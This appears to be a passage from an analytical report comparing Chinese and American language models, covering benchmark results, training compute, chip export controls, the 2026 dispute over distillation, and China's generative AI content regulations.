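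The separate results for subject knowledge are more informative. GPT-4 correctly answered 73% of college-level questions in English, and Ernie-Bot 4 answered 66%. The five best models on secondary-school questions in English were all American. Chinese models led on the secondary-school questions in Chinese, where Tongyi Qianwen 2 got 85% right, Ernie-Bot 4 got 79%, and GPT-4 Turbo got 71%. Their lead shrank to a few points at college level.

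The human ratings of language ability also depended on the task. The raters thought Ernie-Bot 4 comparable to GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on basic Chinese tasks. On harder Chinese tasks, such as playing a role or handling a delicate social situation, all three OpenAI models, even GPT-3.5, ranked above every Chinese model.

Baidu's claim of parity therefore had some basis. Ernie 4.0 could match GPT-4 on much everyday work in Chinese, but Robin Li had claimed parity in every respect. iFlytek's founder, Liu Qingfeng, had said in May 2023 that SparkDesk would catch up with ChatGPT by the end of October. In the Hong Kong test, Spark 3 beat GPT-3.5 by almost 12 points in Chinese but lost to it by almost 9 in English.

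Tsinghua University and the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory published SuperBench, a comparison of 14 models, in April 2024. Le reported in *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings* that Ernie Bot 4.0 and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 were the best Chinese models. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 led in understanding meaning, writing code and following instructions. The researchers found "obvious gaps" in the Chinese models' coding and ability to carry out tasks in realistic settings, though these models did better on Chinese text.

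SuperBench shows that China still trailed the leaders that spring, but it does not quite show that China trailed the original GPT-4. Claude 3 was only weeks old, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4 several times since March 2023, so a Chinese model could have equalled the first GPT-4 and still scored below the newer models.

### How scores can mislead

The language of a test can completely change how models rank, and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, is an extreme case. A small Chinese model, with 15 billion parameters, scored 57.4% on it in July 2023, according to its developers' paper, *BatGPT* (2023). *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports that Mixtral 8x7B, a French model from December 2023, scored only 50.3% on C-Eval's test questions. Yet Mixtral scores slightly higher than GPT-3.5 on Epoch AI's broad index of ability.

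Developers who report their own results also have some freedom in how they run a test. The same Mixtral model scored from 46.1% to 54.6% on C-Eval, depending on whether the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt and which part of the question set they used. A company can gain several points without cheating by trying several settings and publishing the best score.

Test questions can also end up in the training data, so that a model partly remembers answers instead of working them out. C-Eval has some protection against this. The *Language Adaptation* researchers could mark 1,346 of the questions themselves, but for another 12,342 they had to submit their model's answers to an official leaderboard, which makes it harder to train on the answer key. Leaks are still possible, because C-Eval takes its questions from real exams and the answers may be elsewhere online. The Hong Kong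 comparison may have the same problem. Some of its Chinese questions came from the 2023 high-school entrance exams, which developers of later models could have included in their data, whereas its English questions included unpublished university tests. This could account for part of the Chinese models' lead in school subjects, although the researchers who ran the comparison attribute it to the models' training in Chinese.

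Some of the testers had an interest in Chinese models doing well. Tsinghua, which ran SuperBench, has also helped develop GLM models, one of which ranked among the top Chinese entries. The Xinhua Institute belongs to a state that wants its AI industry to look strong. Both still ranked the American models first, and their interest in the opposite result makes that ranking more credible.

### Combining many benchmarks into one scale

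The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces the dependence on any one test. Epoch AI starts from the scores of hundreds of models on many benchmarks, most of which only some of the models have taken. It then assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how capable the model is and how hard the benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the model should get half of the benchmark right. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing the ones that best fit the known scores. This can put two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

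Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 116.6 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.8, so nine points is about the difference between those two models. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of the benchmark scores and recalculating the index from each.

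This kind of index is well suited to judging whether a model is GPT-4-level, but it can't correct for leaks that affect public benchmarks in general. It also leaves out models with scores on too few of the tests, which is a serious limitation for China in 2023.

### When China matched GPT-4

These are the main steps by which Chinese models approached and passed GPT-4 on the index:

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Error range |
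|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | September 2023 | 111.8 | 99.6–118.0 |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | November 2023 | 117.3 | 108.2–122.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | May 2024 | 125.5 | 118.2–128.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 129.3 | 122.1–131.4 |
| *GPT-4, for comparison* | OpenAI | March 2023 | 125.8 | 118.6–130.4 |

Yi-34B was the first Chinese model on the index to pass GPT-3.5, eleven months after ChatGPT launched. This supports Dou's December 2023 statement.

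DeepSeek-V2 was the first Chinese model to equal GPT-4. It came out on 7 May 2024, just under 14 months after GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. It scored 0.2 points lower than GPT-4, but Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal. The first Chinese model to score higher than GPT-4 came out in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4.

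The result is sensitive to small changes. When Epoch AI recalculated the index with more data in 2026, DeepSeek-V2 scored 1.5 points below GPT-4. By the one-point rule, the first match would then be Alibaba's Qwen2-72B in June 2024, just under 15 months after GPT-4. GPT-4's error range also covers twelve points, more than the difference between it and GPT-3.5, and overlaps with Yi-34B's. Yi-34B could therefore have matched GPT-4 in November 2023, but this is unlikely because its central score was more than eight points lower.

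A bigger reason to suspect an earlier date is that the index does not include Ernie 4.0 or GLM-4. The lag would be only seven months if Ernie 4.0 was as good as GPT-4 when Baidu presented it in October 2023, but the Hong Kong results suggest that it was not, at least outside Chinese. On college-level questions in English, Ernie-Bot 4 scored seven points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI rates four points below the original. The SuperBench results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. May 2024 is therefore the best single estimate, with a plausible range from late 2023 for work in Chinese to September 2024 on the strictest count.

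### The gap since then

Epoch AI found that Chinese models took 14 months to match GPT-4, their longest lag behind American models between 2023 and the end of 2025. For each day in that period, it measured how much earlier an American model had reached the level of the best Chinese model then available. The lag averaged seven months and was never shorter than four. American developers built every model that led the index during that time.

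The gap did not shrink steadily. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.3, higher than o1-mini, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier. But by December 2025 no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, also shows a large gap in 2023 and a small one in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American models led the best Chinese ones by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023, depending on the benchmark. By comparison, GPT-4 had led GPT-3.5 by about 16 points on MMLU and 19 in programming. The Next Web dates the Stanford gaps to May 2023, while other accounts put them at the end of the year. Gaps that large in May would fit well with the Xinhua and CLUE tests,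 which placed Chinese models behind GPT-3.5, but at the end of the year they would be harder to reconcile with Dou's statement and Yi-34B's score.

Stanford puts the March 2026 gap at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503, and Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 1,464. Arena calculates scores much as chess federations rate players, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, its predictions of how people vote would stay the same, but the percentage gap would fall to 1.6%. A 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

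This lead is narrow, but it reflects which answers people like, and that can hide differences on harder work. This may be why The Next Web reports that American and Chinese models traded the lead several times on Arena, while Epoch AI found American models always in front. The Next Web also reports that DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, but Caixin Global reports that it was 0.4% behind.

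Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 show a clearer gap. The four-month lag it found is for open-weight models from any country, but it is a reasonable guide to China because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The figure generously counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, fits either figure. It scored above GPT-5, released the previous August, but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November.

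Epoch AI gives two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The leading American companies also do not always release their best models, so a comparison of public models can miss part of their lead.

### Which estimates of 2023 came closest

DeepSeek-V2's lag of 14 months was two months too long for "months, not years", taken as under a year, and ten months too short for a constant lead of "two or three years". Brad Smith's "months" was therefore the better forecast, although DeepSeek was not among the organisations he had named. On the strict count, which gives a date of September 2024, the two views were about equally wrong.

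Jeffrey Ding's figure was the closest, though he did not offer it as a forecast for GPT-4. He had said that Chinese laboratories took a year and a half to two years to match GPT-3. The same estimate for GPT-4 would have been a few months too long, or right on the strict count. Robin Li's estimate of two months was the worst, since matching even GPT-3.5 seems to have taken Chinese developers most of a year.

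Toner, Xiao and Ding's estimate of two or three years could still have been accurate in June 2023. Chinese models had by then matched GPT-3, which was three years old, but apparently not GPT-3.5, which was seven months old. This suggests a gap of between seven months and three years, and Epoch AI's index starts too late to narrow the range. If the estimate was right, Chinese developers closed much of the gap within a year, and Toner, Xiao and Ding would have been wrong to treat it as stable.

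These dates also matter to the argument about a pause. If American laboratories had stopped for six months in March 2023 and Chinese ones had kept to their actual pace, the United States would still have been about eight months ahead. Governments would have had to renew the pause twice before China caught up.

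## Chips, computing power and reliance on American work

Toner, Xiao and Ding thought Chinese developers could follow American ones but would struggle to lead, because they relied on foreign research and had trouble getting advanced chips. The chip shortage did little to stop them from following, since Chinese companies matched GPT-4 with a small fraction of its estimated training compute. It has probably done more to keep them from leading. Nobody knows whether China would slow down if America did, because American developers never paused.

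### How much compute Chinese models used

Ding and Xiao reported training compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One of these units is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Inspur's Yuan 1.0, from October 2021, took 4,095 units, slightly more than the 3,650 that OpenAI had used for GPT-3:

4,095 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 operations

That is roughly a sixtieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. A Chinese company could therefore complete a training run of GPT-3's size within a year and a half of OpenAI, but OpenAI then used almost seventy times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.

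Other Chinese runs were much smaller. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after 40 billion tokens (words and word fragments), using 796 petaFLOP/s-days of compute. A common rule drawn from DeepMind's Chinchilla recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 4 trillion for PanGu-α's 200 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as it got. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days on 128 Nvidia chips but cut this to 35 days. Ding and Xiao took such cases as evidence that a lack of compute had made some Chinese models worse.

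The survey's table is less reliable than its text. For Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the text gives 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.1 × 10^23 operations, but the table gives 4.2 × 10^22, less than a seventh as much. For the smaller ERNIE 3.0, the table gives 2.4 × 10^18, but the 10 billion parameters and 375 billion tokens listed in the same row would require nearly ten thousand times more. The table's figure for Yuan 1.0, 4.1 × 10^23, is too high, apparently because someone rounded a petaFLOP/s-day up to 10^20 operations.

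Several Chinese companies released stronger models in late 2023. Their training compute can be estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Alibaba Cloud's model page, *Qwen-72B-Chat*, lists 72 billion parameters and "over 3 trillion tokens", which gives 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 operations. *Yi* (2024) gives 01.AI's figures for its own model. For DeepSeek 67B, the token count comes from *The Fine Line* (2024), a study that tracked how models improved during training.

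| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Fraction of GPT-4's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1/16 |
| DeepSeek 67B | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 1/26 |
| Yi-34B (01.AI) | 34 billion | 3.1 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | 1/33 |

The fractions are only as accurate as the estimate for GPT-4. The table also leaves out Baidu's Ernie 4.0, possibly the best Chinese model of the time, because Baidu did not publish the model's size or training data.

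All three models are much smaller than Yuan 1.0 but used about two to four times its compute. Their developers had moved from adding parameters to adding data, and this worked well. DeepSeek 67B's score on MMLU rose from 37% after 200 billion tokens to 72% after 2 trillion, according to *The Fine Line*. Alibaba Cloud lists a score of 74% for the chat version of Qwen-72B, between GPT-3.5's 69% and GPT-4's 83%. On programming tasks it scored 65%, below GPT-3.5's 73%.

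A company could train a model with little compute without being short of chips. 01.AI chose 34 billion parameters so that people could run the model on a consumer graphics card. It then used about three times as much training data as it thought was optimal for its compute, because a small, heavily trained model is cheaper to run. A company with unlimited chips might have made the same choice for that market, though it would probably have trained a larger model as well.

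DeepSeek later built a model that outscored GPT-4 with less training compute. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model that works through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates R1's total at 4 × 10^24 operations, less than a fifth of GPT-4's. R1 scored more than 13 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, a bigger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

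China was still much further behind in compute than in ability. Epoch AI found that from late 2021 to January 2025, the compute of the largest Chinese language models grew about 2.9 times a year, while that of the largest models elsewhere grew 4.8 times. At their slower rate, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the compute others were already using, yet they lagged in ability by only seven months on average. They evidently got more out of each operation than the Americans had when they first reached the same level. Some of that gain came from their own engineering, and some from reaching that level later, when better methods were known.

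### Nvidia's chips and the American export controls

Of the 26 Chinese models in the survey, 17 relied on chips designed by the American company Nvidia, six had developers who did not say whose chips they used, and three used only Chinese chips. Those three were PanGu-α and a model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, and BaGuaLu, which ran on a Sunway supercomputer with fairly dated processors. Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

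In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of Nvidia's two most advanced AI chips, the A100 and H100. Sellers needed a licence for any buyer based in China, even a civilian one, as the Center for Humane Technology pointed out in correcting an interview with Ding. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24* explains that the rules left a gap because they covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on its calculation speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips.

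The second limit mattered because developers divide a large training run among thousands of chips, which have to share their results constantly. Slow connections leave chips idle. Nvidia promptly slowed its chips' connections to just under the limit and kept selling them, for example by modifying the H100 to make the H800. According to the Center for AI Safety, Chinese companies bought $5 billion of the modified chips. In October 2023 the United States dropped the limit on data exchange, so chips with high enough computing performance needed a licence however slow their connections were.

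For most of 2023, then, Chinese companies could legally buy chips good enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. DeepSeek's later work suggests how many they would have needed. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours. Dividing the compute estimate for V3 by those hours gives the chips' average speed. At that speed, the same cluster would have needed 13 to 14 months to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training, and 10,000 H800s about 12 weeks. Either run would have cost about $40 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, not counting salaries, research or failed experiments.

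This calculation is somewhat generous to Chinese developers in 2023. DeepSeek credited V3's low cost to designing its algorithms, software and hardware together, and it had another year to learn how to do this. But older chips would have been a serious handicap. Baidu's researchers estimated that 2,048 of Nvidia's earlier V100 chips would take 28 days to train ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Those chips would have needed about five years for a training run of GPT-4's size.

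The controls also let Chinese companies keep the chips they already had. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s a year after the 2023 rules covered them, presumably having bought them while the sale was legal. In 2023 Chinese developers could also still legally rent restricted chips through American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. 01.AI built software that spread its work over several cloud services, depending on where chips were available, though its paper does not name the providers. Epoch AI found from job advertisements that Chinese start-ups have since rented computing power from domestic firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and have begun building their own data centres. Smugglers have also brought some chips into China.

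Chinese chips were a poor substitute for Western ones. Earlier American restrictions had already stopped TSMC in Taiwan from making Huawei's most advanced AI chips, according to The China Project's *ChatGPT and China*. Nvidia also had CUDA, its widely used programming system. The software for Chinese chips is still unstable and badly documented, which is one reason Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. American limits on chipmaking equipment also make it expensive for China to produce its own chips in large numbers.

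The China Project predicted in April 2023 that the slower Nvidia chips would be a manageable handicap at first and a growing one later. It also argued that the export controls could strengthen Chinese companies by encouraging them to write more efficient software and by creating a market for domestic chips. DeepSeek's efficiency fits the claim about software, although the company might have pursued efficiency just as hard without the controls, to save money. Continued reliance on Nvidia so far counts against the claim about domestic chips.

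Export controls are only part of the reason for China's smaller training runs. In Epoch AI's data, the growth of Chinese compute slowed around October 2021, a year before the controls began. The date is uncertain, but another way of fitting the trend puts the change earlier. Money is also part of the explanation. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings.

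By 2026, leading Chinese developers described the shortage as a serious problem. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Both men have an interest in attracting more chips and investment. But developers use most of their research computing power for experiments rather than the final training run, so a shortage limits the discovery of new methods more than the copying of known ones.

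### How much Chinese developers owed to American research

Chinese companies were open about borrowing from American work. According to *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023), Alibaba adopted the approach of LLaMA, a model from the American company Meta. Alibaba also started with a vocabulary published by OpenAI (the list of word fragments into which OpenAI's models divide text) and added Chinese characters and words. 01.AI based its code on LLaMA too.

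Alibaba and 01.AI borrowed substantially from Meta by using a model design that they already knew would work. But they trained their own parameters from scratch instead of adapting Meta's, and they collected and filtered their own training data. 01.AI attributes its model's performance mainly to the quality of that data.

The slipstream argument depends on the value of that knowledge. A leading laboratory has to try many methods, most of which fail, while a follower can use its limited compute on the ones that succeeded. If the leader stops making discoveries, the follower has to do this trial and error itself, and a Chinese developer would have to do it with fewer chips. On this reasoning, an American slowdown would also slow China.

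A pause would probably not have delayed Chinese developers much in matching GPT-4, because they did not need any new American discoveries to do it. Chinchilla and LLaMA were both public before the pause letter, and Nvidia's slower chips were on sale. OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, yet DeepSeek matched it in about 14 months. The proposed pause also covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so Meta could have gone on publishing weaker models for others to learn from.

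The slipstream argument is stronger for what came after GPT-4. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, which showed that the approach worked and gave competitors a reason to invest in it. Several other laboratories followed within months, including DeepSeek with R1, sometimes using several times less compute. DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model anyway, since it had already developed new methods, including a way to train models by trial and error that needed less compute. But Chinese developers have not yet had to keep up their pace without an American model ahead of them.

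There is little direct evidence of how much effort a follower saves. If copying the leaders saves work, followers should spend less on experiments and a larger share of their compute on final training runs. Epoch AI checked this after two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (the newer name of Zhipu AI), disclosed their research spending as they prepared to go public. MiniMax spent a relatively large share on final training, but Z.ai did not. Both spent most of their research compute on other things, so they still had to run experiments even though they could copy the leaders.

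By July 2026, prominent American developers were in turn building products on Chinese open-weight models, Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Chinese laboratories can also learn from each other's published work. A slowdown in America would leave them with more to draw on than it would have in 2023, when Meta's models were the main ones that others copied.

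### The dispute over distillation

In 2026 the argument over China's dependence turned to distillation, a more direct form of borrowing in which developers train a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. On 23 April the White House accused China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign groups were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and tricks to extract protected information from the models, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

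American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. In September the United States publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. China's commerce ministry took a harder line than the officials in Chengdu and called the charges groundless. It said distillation was a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai portrayed the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models.

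A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), gives the best account of what Chinese developers do. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

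Distillation is legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems. It appeals to companies with few chips because an answer that takes a lot of computing to produce has to be generated only once and can then be reused in training. It also needs far less text than a model's main training, which takes trillions of tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to pass much of R1's ability on to smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

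Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously and gave no measurements. The documents Reuters reviewed show that distillation is common, but not how much it helps.

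The technical evidence suggests that distillation helps a great deal but is not enough on its own. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers scored 62% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 34%. The student model therefore has to be fairly capable already, which takes chips and ordinary training. Epoch AI also thinks that a model still needs training through its own trial and error to gain broad reasoning ability.

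Distillation is an even less convincing explanation for how Chinese models matched GPT-4 in 2024. The projects that Reuters describes in detail all date from November 2024 or later, at least six months after DeepSeek-V2 was released. Earlier developers could have trained on GPT-4's answers without saying so. But 01.AI reports that it fine-tuned Yi on fewer than 10,000 examples, each checked by its own engineers, and most of the model's ability came from earlier pretraining on trillions of tokens.

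The American charge is more plausible for the most recent models, because Chinese developers are now close behind much stronger systems. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks with far less computing power, according to DW. Anthropic had earlier accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

If Washington is right about distillation, the slipstream argument is more accurate now than it was in 2023. A published method stays useful after its inventors stop work, but a model that learns from another's answers gains less as it approaches its teacher's level. American companies could also cut off access to those answers, without pausing research, by keeping their best models to themselves. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave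 developers waiting for somebody else's next breakthrough.

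## What China's content rules required of AI developers

From August 2023, Chinese companies had to convince the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, that a chatbot would not produce forbidden material before they could offer it to the public. They could still train models as powerful as their chips allowed. Officials had first written such rules for news feeds and face-swapping apps. By early 2024, a standards committee had turned the rules into a test with pass marks, which a chatbot could fail by answering forbidden questions or by refusing too many permitted ones.

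### News feeds and face swaps

In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his company's app Toutiao, the most popular news app in China, did not need an editor-in-chief. Its algorithm picked stories each user would probably want to read, and Zhang said it was not his company's job to teach users values. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, soon replied that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms.

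*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) follows the country's AI rules back to a quarrel between the People's Daily and ByteDance's news app, Toutiao. In September 2017 the newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms in articles on three consecutive days. That December the Beijing office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Toutiao's managers, who two days later replaced the app's default channel with one promoting the party's line. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Another regulator permanently banned a ByteDance joke-sharing app, and the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public.

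Sheehan thinks the party mainly objected to losing control over which stories people saw, though Toutiao also had faults such as misleading medical advertisements. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao left that decision to an algorithm. Chatbots make the problem worse because no person chooses their sentences.

The CAC's other early worry was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another in a clip from a television drama, and the video spread widely. In August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. The CAC responded with hasty rules on online video that November. According to Sheehan's study (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), the CAC got both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes onto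 a list of legal priorities that the party's Central Committee issued in December 2020.

The rules on recommendation algorithms came first. The CAC and three other agencies signed them on 31 December 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. DigiChina translated them as the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). Companies had to spread "positive energy" and manually intervene so that front pages and lists of popular searches showed material in line with "mainstream value orientations". The rules also had aims unrelated to censorship. They gave users the right to switch off personalised recommendations and protected workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. The CAC added the protection for workers after a magazine described delivery riders running red lights to meet an app's deadlines.

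The same rules created the algorithm registry, an official database that the CAC later used for chatbots. A company had to file if its service had "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. Within ten working days of launching the service, it had to describe its algorithm and submit a self-assessment. It also had to carry out a security assessment. If the papers were complete, the CAC had 30 working days to accept the filing and publish a filing number. As written, the rules allowed companies to register after launch, and incomplete papers were the only stated reason for rejection.

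The registry was clumsy at first. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that some companies had to make more than five filings for one app, each for a different algorithm. When CAC officials first met companies to discuss their filings, the officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that the companies had to explain it in metaphors.

The CAC and two ministries finished the next set of rules, on "deep synthesis", on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The term came from the technology company Tencent, whose policy institute had promoted it in 2020 as less alarming than "deepfake". Tencent's report described many legitimate uses of the technology, which may have backfired, because the regulators adopted the term with a much wider definition that included text written by AI. Providers had to review what users typed and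 what the system produced, mark generated content, and keep to "the correct political direction".

When ChatGPT appeared, China already had rules that covered most chatbots on paper. The CAC thought these rules were inadequate. The labels they required are useful on fake videos but less so on text, and the rules applied only to services provided over the internet. Officials began drafting new rules within months.

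### What officials meant by "controllable"

In a 2018 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, said the country must ensure that AI is "safe, reliable, and controllable". The Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure". Sheehan found no sign that Xi had directed the AI rules in detail, though he has done so in some other areas. The speech set a goal, and officials had to decide what it meant in practice.

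"Controllable" could mean that people stay in charge of an AI system and can stop it. A committee connected to the science ministry used the idea this way in 2021, when it said humans should keep control of AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. But the CAC, which policed online content, wrote the binding rules, and in them control came to mean that a company could determine what its service would tell the public. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment drew a similar contrast between California, which requires companies to plan for a system that could escape human control or kill many people, and China, whose rules focus more on information control and data protection.

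Sheehan identifies three main motives behind the Chinese rules. The most important is to make AI serve the party's agenda, above all by controlling information to preserve political stability. Officials also want to deal with AI's effects on ordinary people, such as delivery riders, and to make China the world leader in the technology. He thinks they would also like China to lead the world in regulating AI, but that this had little influence on the rules. These motives can conflict. A rule strict enough to prevent every politically embarrassing answer might also prevent Chinese companies from releasing chatbots, and the CAC's first draft came close to doing that.

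### How the April draft changed by July

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023. It and six other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The comparison below uses two English translations, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

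| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Article 2: research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Article 2: services to the public in mainland China only |
| Values | Article 4: content must reflect core socialist values, with a list of banned content | Article 4: almost the same |
| Accuracy of output | Article 4: content must be "true and accurate" | Article 4: providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
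| Training data | Article 7: providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Article 7: providers must take effective measures to improve the data in these respects |
| Forbidden output | Article 15: filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Article 14: stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
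| Assessment and filing | Article 6: every service to the public | Article 17: services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity to mobilise people |
| Fines | Article 20: 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | Article 21: none beyond those in other laws |

The change to the accuracy rule mattered most to developers. Every large language model sometimes states falsehoods, and nobody can check each sentence in a training set taken from millions of websites. Sheehan called the draft's truthfulness requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle". Under the final version, a provider that has made a serious effort to improve accuracy has not necessarily broken the rules if its chatbot gets a date wrong.

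The ban on political content stayed just as strict. Article 4 still forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. It also bans terrorist content, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Providers are still responsible, as producers, for whatever their chatbots generate. This gives the party someone to hold to account, which it didn't have when Toutiao's algorithm chose the news.

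The draft rules set a maximum fine of only about $14,000, so dropping it from the final version made little difference. Officials could suspend the service under both versions, which was the more serious threat.

Article 2 of the final version exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers all research, but the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering research only when it leads to a public service, so the exemption may partly have been a clarification. Either way, the final version made clear that developers could train and test a model in private.

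The rules thus depend on a service's reach among the public, regardless of how capable its model is. A university could train a model stronger than GPT-4 for its own research without filing, while a start-up with a weak public chatbot would have to file. That May, Sam Altman had suggested nearly the opposite to American senators, with licences only for models above a threshold of computing power or ability. Neither Article 17 nor the definitions at the end of the Measures explains when a service counts as able to shape opinion or mobilise people. Access through a programming interface counts as a service. Many Chinese developers released open-weight models, but no article mentions such releases.

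Sources don't establish exactly who persuaded the CAC to relax the draft. The CAC often consults widely, sometimes asking more than a hundred experts about a single regulation, and Chinese companies and scholars debated this draft more actively than usual. The economic planning commission and the science ministry, which both had reasons to protect the industry, were among the bodies that co-signed the final version. The change also fits a pattern described by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), in which China cracked down on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022 and then loosened its restrictions to help the economy.

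### The standard that set the pass marks

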